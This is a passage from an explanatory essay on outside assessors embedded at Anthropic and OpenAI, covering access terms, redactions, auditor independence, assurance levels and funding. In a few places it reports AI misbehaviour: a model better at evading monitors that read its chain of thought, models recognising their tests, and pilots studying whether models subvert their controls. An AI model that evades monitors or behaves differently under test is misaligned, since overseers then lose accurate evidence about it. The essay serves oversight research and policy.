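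Assessors inside the company have access to more evidence. They can read records of the model doing real work for staff, where there is no test for it to recognise. They can also compare earlier checkpoints and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The chain of thought has limits as evidence too, because, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

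### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. The aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" With Employee-Level Access* (Sizov, 2026), METR's six staff have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Sizov also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

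OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilots, each limited to an agreed subject.

| Assessor | People and time | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the company's monitors |
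| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A continuing collaboration | The inner workings of models during training |

OpenAI gives outside assessors selective access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lists a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety-case documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI chose the training run for METR's study, but METR sets the priorities within it.

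In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access for outside researchers, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit any, but concludes that the pilots don't meet the pledge. The pilots may still lead to that level of access, as Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

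The rules on what assessors may publish matter as much as their access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI can ask its assessors to remove confidential information more generally and to delay publication. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

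Two of OpenAI's conditions could keep important findings from the public. Under one, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it can't establish the gap independently and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

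Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, on the condition that it not publish results about such models. Yet Apollo expects some of the most serious risks to arise during internal use. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will read them.

To compensate, the assessors have negotiated the right to describe the constraints on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing. In New York, by contrast, an auditor's client can pay for a hiring audit and then keep it private.

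### A finding that needed inside access

The only published results so far come from METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up in the company's research from AI, but less than a doubling. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

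The public statement wasn't false, but readers could have taken it to mean 1.3. Nobody outside could have corrected that impression, because the evidence was in a document they weren't allowed to see.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low. But it also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which suggests that METR wasn't only trying to please the company.

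On the same day, 5 November, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

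The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being understated or its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain.

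Outsiders can't do much to narrow these ranges themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The October announcement limited redactions to narrow categories. The difference may be because METR started the work in August, before the announcement. Its next reports will show whether the narrower rule holds.

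Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But a company that simply wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and a reader can't tell which motive was behind the redactions. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted that evidence differently, but experts outside the arrangement can't see it.

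### Whether METR is independent enough

AP (2026) called METR an "independent monitoring group" when it reported the estimate. Gyges (2026) had already disputed METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The evidence for the first complaint comes from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its reports. METR did question the emphasis of Anthropic's public statement, which is some evidence against capture, but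 one disagreement over wording is weak evidence. A finding that led Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be stronger.

The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can publish its findings but can't order changes, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Removing financial conflicts of interest wouldn't fix this, because METR depends on Anthropic for access, and any evaluator that wants to be let back in has a reason to soften its criticism.

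METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. In August METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to refuse such payment. It also disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an assessor that holds a frontier company's secrets becomes a target, and companies can reasonably ask how well it protects those secrets.

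Transluce also takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Other assessors have closer commercial ties to the companies. Goodfire analyses how models work internally, and its findings are meant primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. In ISO/IEC's terms, a consultant working under the developer's control is still a first party. Goodfire's work is a weak form of outside assessment, though it may well make the models safer.

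Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That would average $200 million a year from each, far more than METR has raised. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust the models. Anthropic itself has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

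Companies that joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September 2026, pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Evaluators under any of these arrangements could claim to fit that phrase, from a nonprofit that refuses payment to a consulting firm paid by the company it evaluates. Under Anthropic's own, stricter test, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture passes depends on how large Anthropic's fees are compared with the firm's other business, and on whether its evaluators would lose their jobs without those fees.

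### Four levels of assurance

When an assessor reports that a company's safeguards work, the reader needs to know how much of that conclusion came from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What an auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
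| AAL-2 | The company's wider practices hold up, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The same across the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews, internal data and a view of the whole company. A six-week study of selected tests is closer to AAL-1, even if the assessors are highly skilled.

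The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also cover the organisation, because harm can come from the hardware, software or people around a model, as it did with the Uber car.

The top two levels are out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. Suppose an auditor wants to rule out that the company has secretly trained a more dangerous model. The company supplies the list of training runs, the logs and the model files, and could omit something from all three. To detect this, the auditor would have to account for the computing hardware independently and show that the model under test is the one in use, without learning secrets that competitors or thieves would want. Brundage and colleagues suggest partial solutions, such as showing the most sensitive material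 to a few auditors on site, or having an AI summarise documents too sensitive to share. They want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research and early trials.

Higher levels would also need continuous auditing. An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days if the company changes the model, so each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they no longer do. This is stricter than AIUC's 12-month certificate. Brundage and colleagues would monitor fast-changing software automatically, periodically review things that change more slowly, such as governance, and add a review after any major release or serious incident.

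Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC. They have relevant experience and an interest in demand for their services. Because that interest gives them a reason to promise more, their judgement that the top levels are infeasible is more credible.

### Removing the conflict when the auditee pays

Developers can currently use contracts, whose terms are rarely public, to influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public reads. Payment adds to that influence, even if no one asks for leniency. Suppose an auditor earns £2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points. The harsh report would then reduce the auditor's expected income by £500,000 in the following year alone.

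Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies, which work on different parts of the problem:

- Disclosure: auditors reveal all financial relationships with the company. At OpenAI, this would include any talks about buying an assessor.
- Standard terms: every auditor works under the same basic conditions, so a company can't shop for one who accepts less access or softer reporting.
- Cooling-off periods: staff wait before moving from auditor to company or the other way, so that nobody audits a former team or a future employer.
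- Other ways of paying: somebody other than the audited company chooses the auditor or controls the fee.

Early versions of the first three exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Transluce will document its working conditions against AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions, which would let readers compare engagements. The publication terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI differ so much that a common standard would already be useful.

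Disclosure is the easiest remedy but also the weakest, because it alerts readers to the £500,000 incentive without removing it. A pool would remove most of that incentive. If all frontier developers paid into a fund according to their revenue, and the fund's board assigned the auditors, an auditor who criticised one company would still get work from the others and might be assigned to the same one again. The board would also need to be independent, because if the same few developers ran the fund, auditors would still depend on them for work.

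The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit American listed companies and can punish them for bad work. The AI version would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. AIUC's joint offering with the American accountants' institute has no such overseer for its technical tests. A register of qualified individuals, like the one Britain may set up, would check people's skills but not the quality of each audit.

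An overseer would help most when readers can't see all the evidence, as with METR's redacted reports. An inspector with clearance could read the redacted evidence and publicly confirm that METR's conclusions follow from it. No such overseer exists, so Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on audit quality in the meantime.

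### Public, private or both

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) sorts recent American proposals by who would do the assessing: auditors of particular uses of AI, private bodies that certify models against set requirements, a single independent or semi-independent tester, a government office that approves models before release, or outsiders embedded in the companies.

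California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to hire any. New York City requires an outside audit of hiring tools. The employer or vendor picks the auditor, and the public sees a summary. Bills before Congress would give government a much larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside the companies. This would be closer to bank examination than METR's arrangement is, because the evaluators wouldn't need the companies' invitation.

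In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared how nine regulated industries are audited to work out which AI audits should involve public bodies and which could be left to private auditors. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the audits most critical to safety, especially those that require access to the model's internals, because the information is sensitive, the possible harm is large, and checking a developer's claims is expensive. Private auditors under public supervision could audit governance and security and run tests that require only a model's outputs, because other industries have established markets for similar work.

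METR's experience at Anthropic supports the first half of this division. A public examiner with legal powers could have demanded the same private report and couldn't have been dismissed for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. It could also have acted on evidence the public wasn't allowed to see, though it might not have told the public any more than METR did, since regulators also keep secrets.

The main argument for private assessors is that they already have the staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as it does for nuclear safety and medicines. METR's assessment used the equivalent of two and a half people. A government that started hiring now would have to draw on the same small group of experts as METR, Apollo and the AI companies, and would probably pay less. A mixed system therefore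 seems the most realistic for now, with private assessors doing much of the testing and a public body choosing them, guaranteeing their access and reading the unredacted report. The public body's three tasks, which current arrangements leave to the companies, don't require hundreds of machine-learning specialists.

Even a well-staffed public body would face technical problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* stresses how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and how little experts agree on which risks matter most. An assessor with full legal powers would still get a misleading score from a model that recognises its tests.

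CDT also sets conditions on what an assessment system should examine. A badly designed one could overlook the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than it protects the public. OpenAI's first four pilots concentrate on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use, and METR's first reports from Anthropic concern the speed of AI research. These are sensible priorities for people who worry about losing control of AI. But the invented bank's customers could not learn from any of this work whether a frontier model that reads their loan applications treats them fairly, and an assessor who spent eleven weeks inside the company that built the model might never have examined that question.
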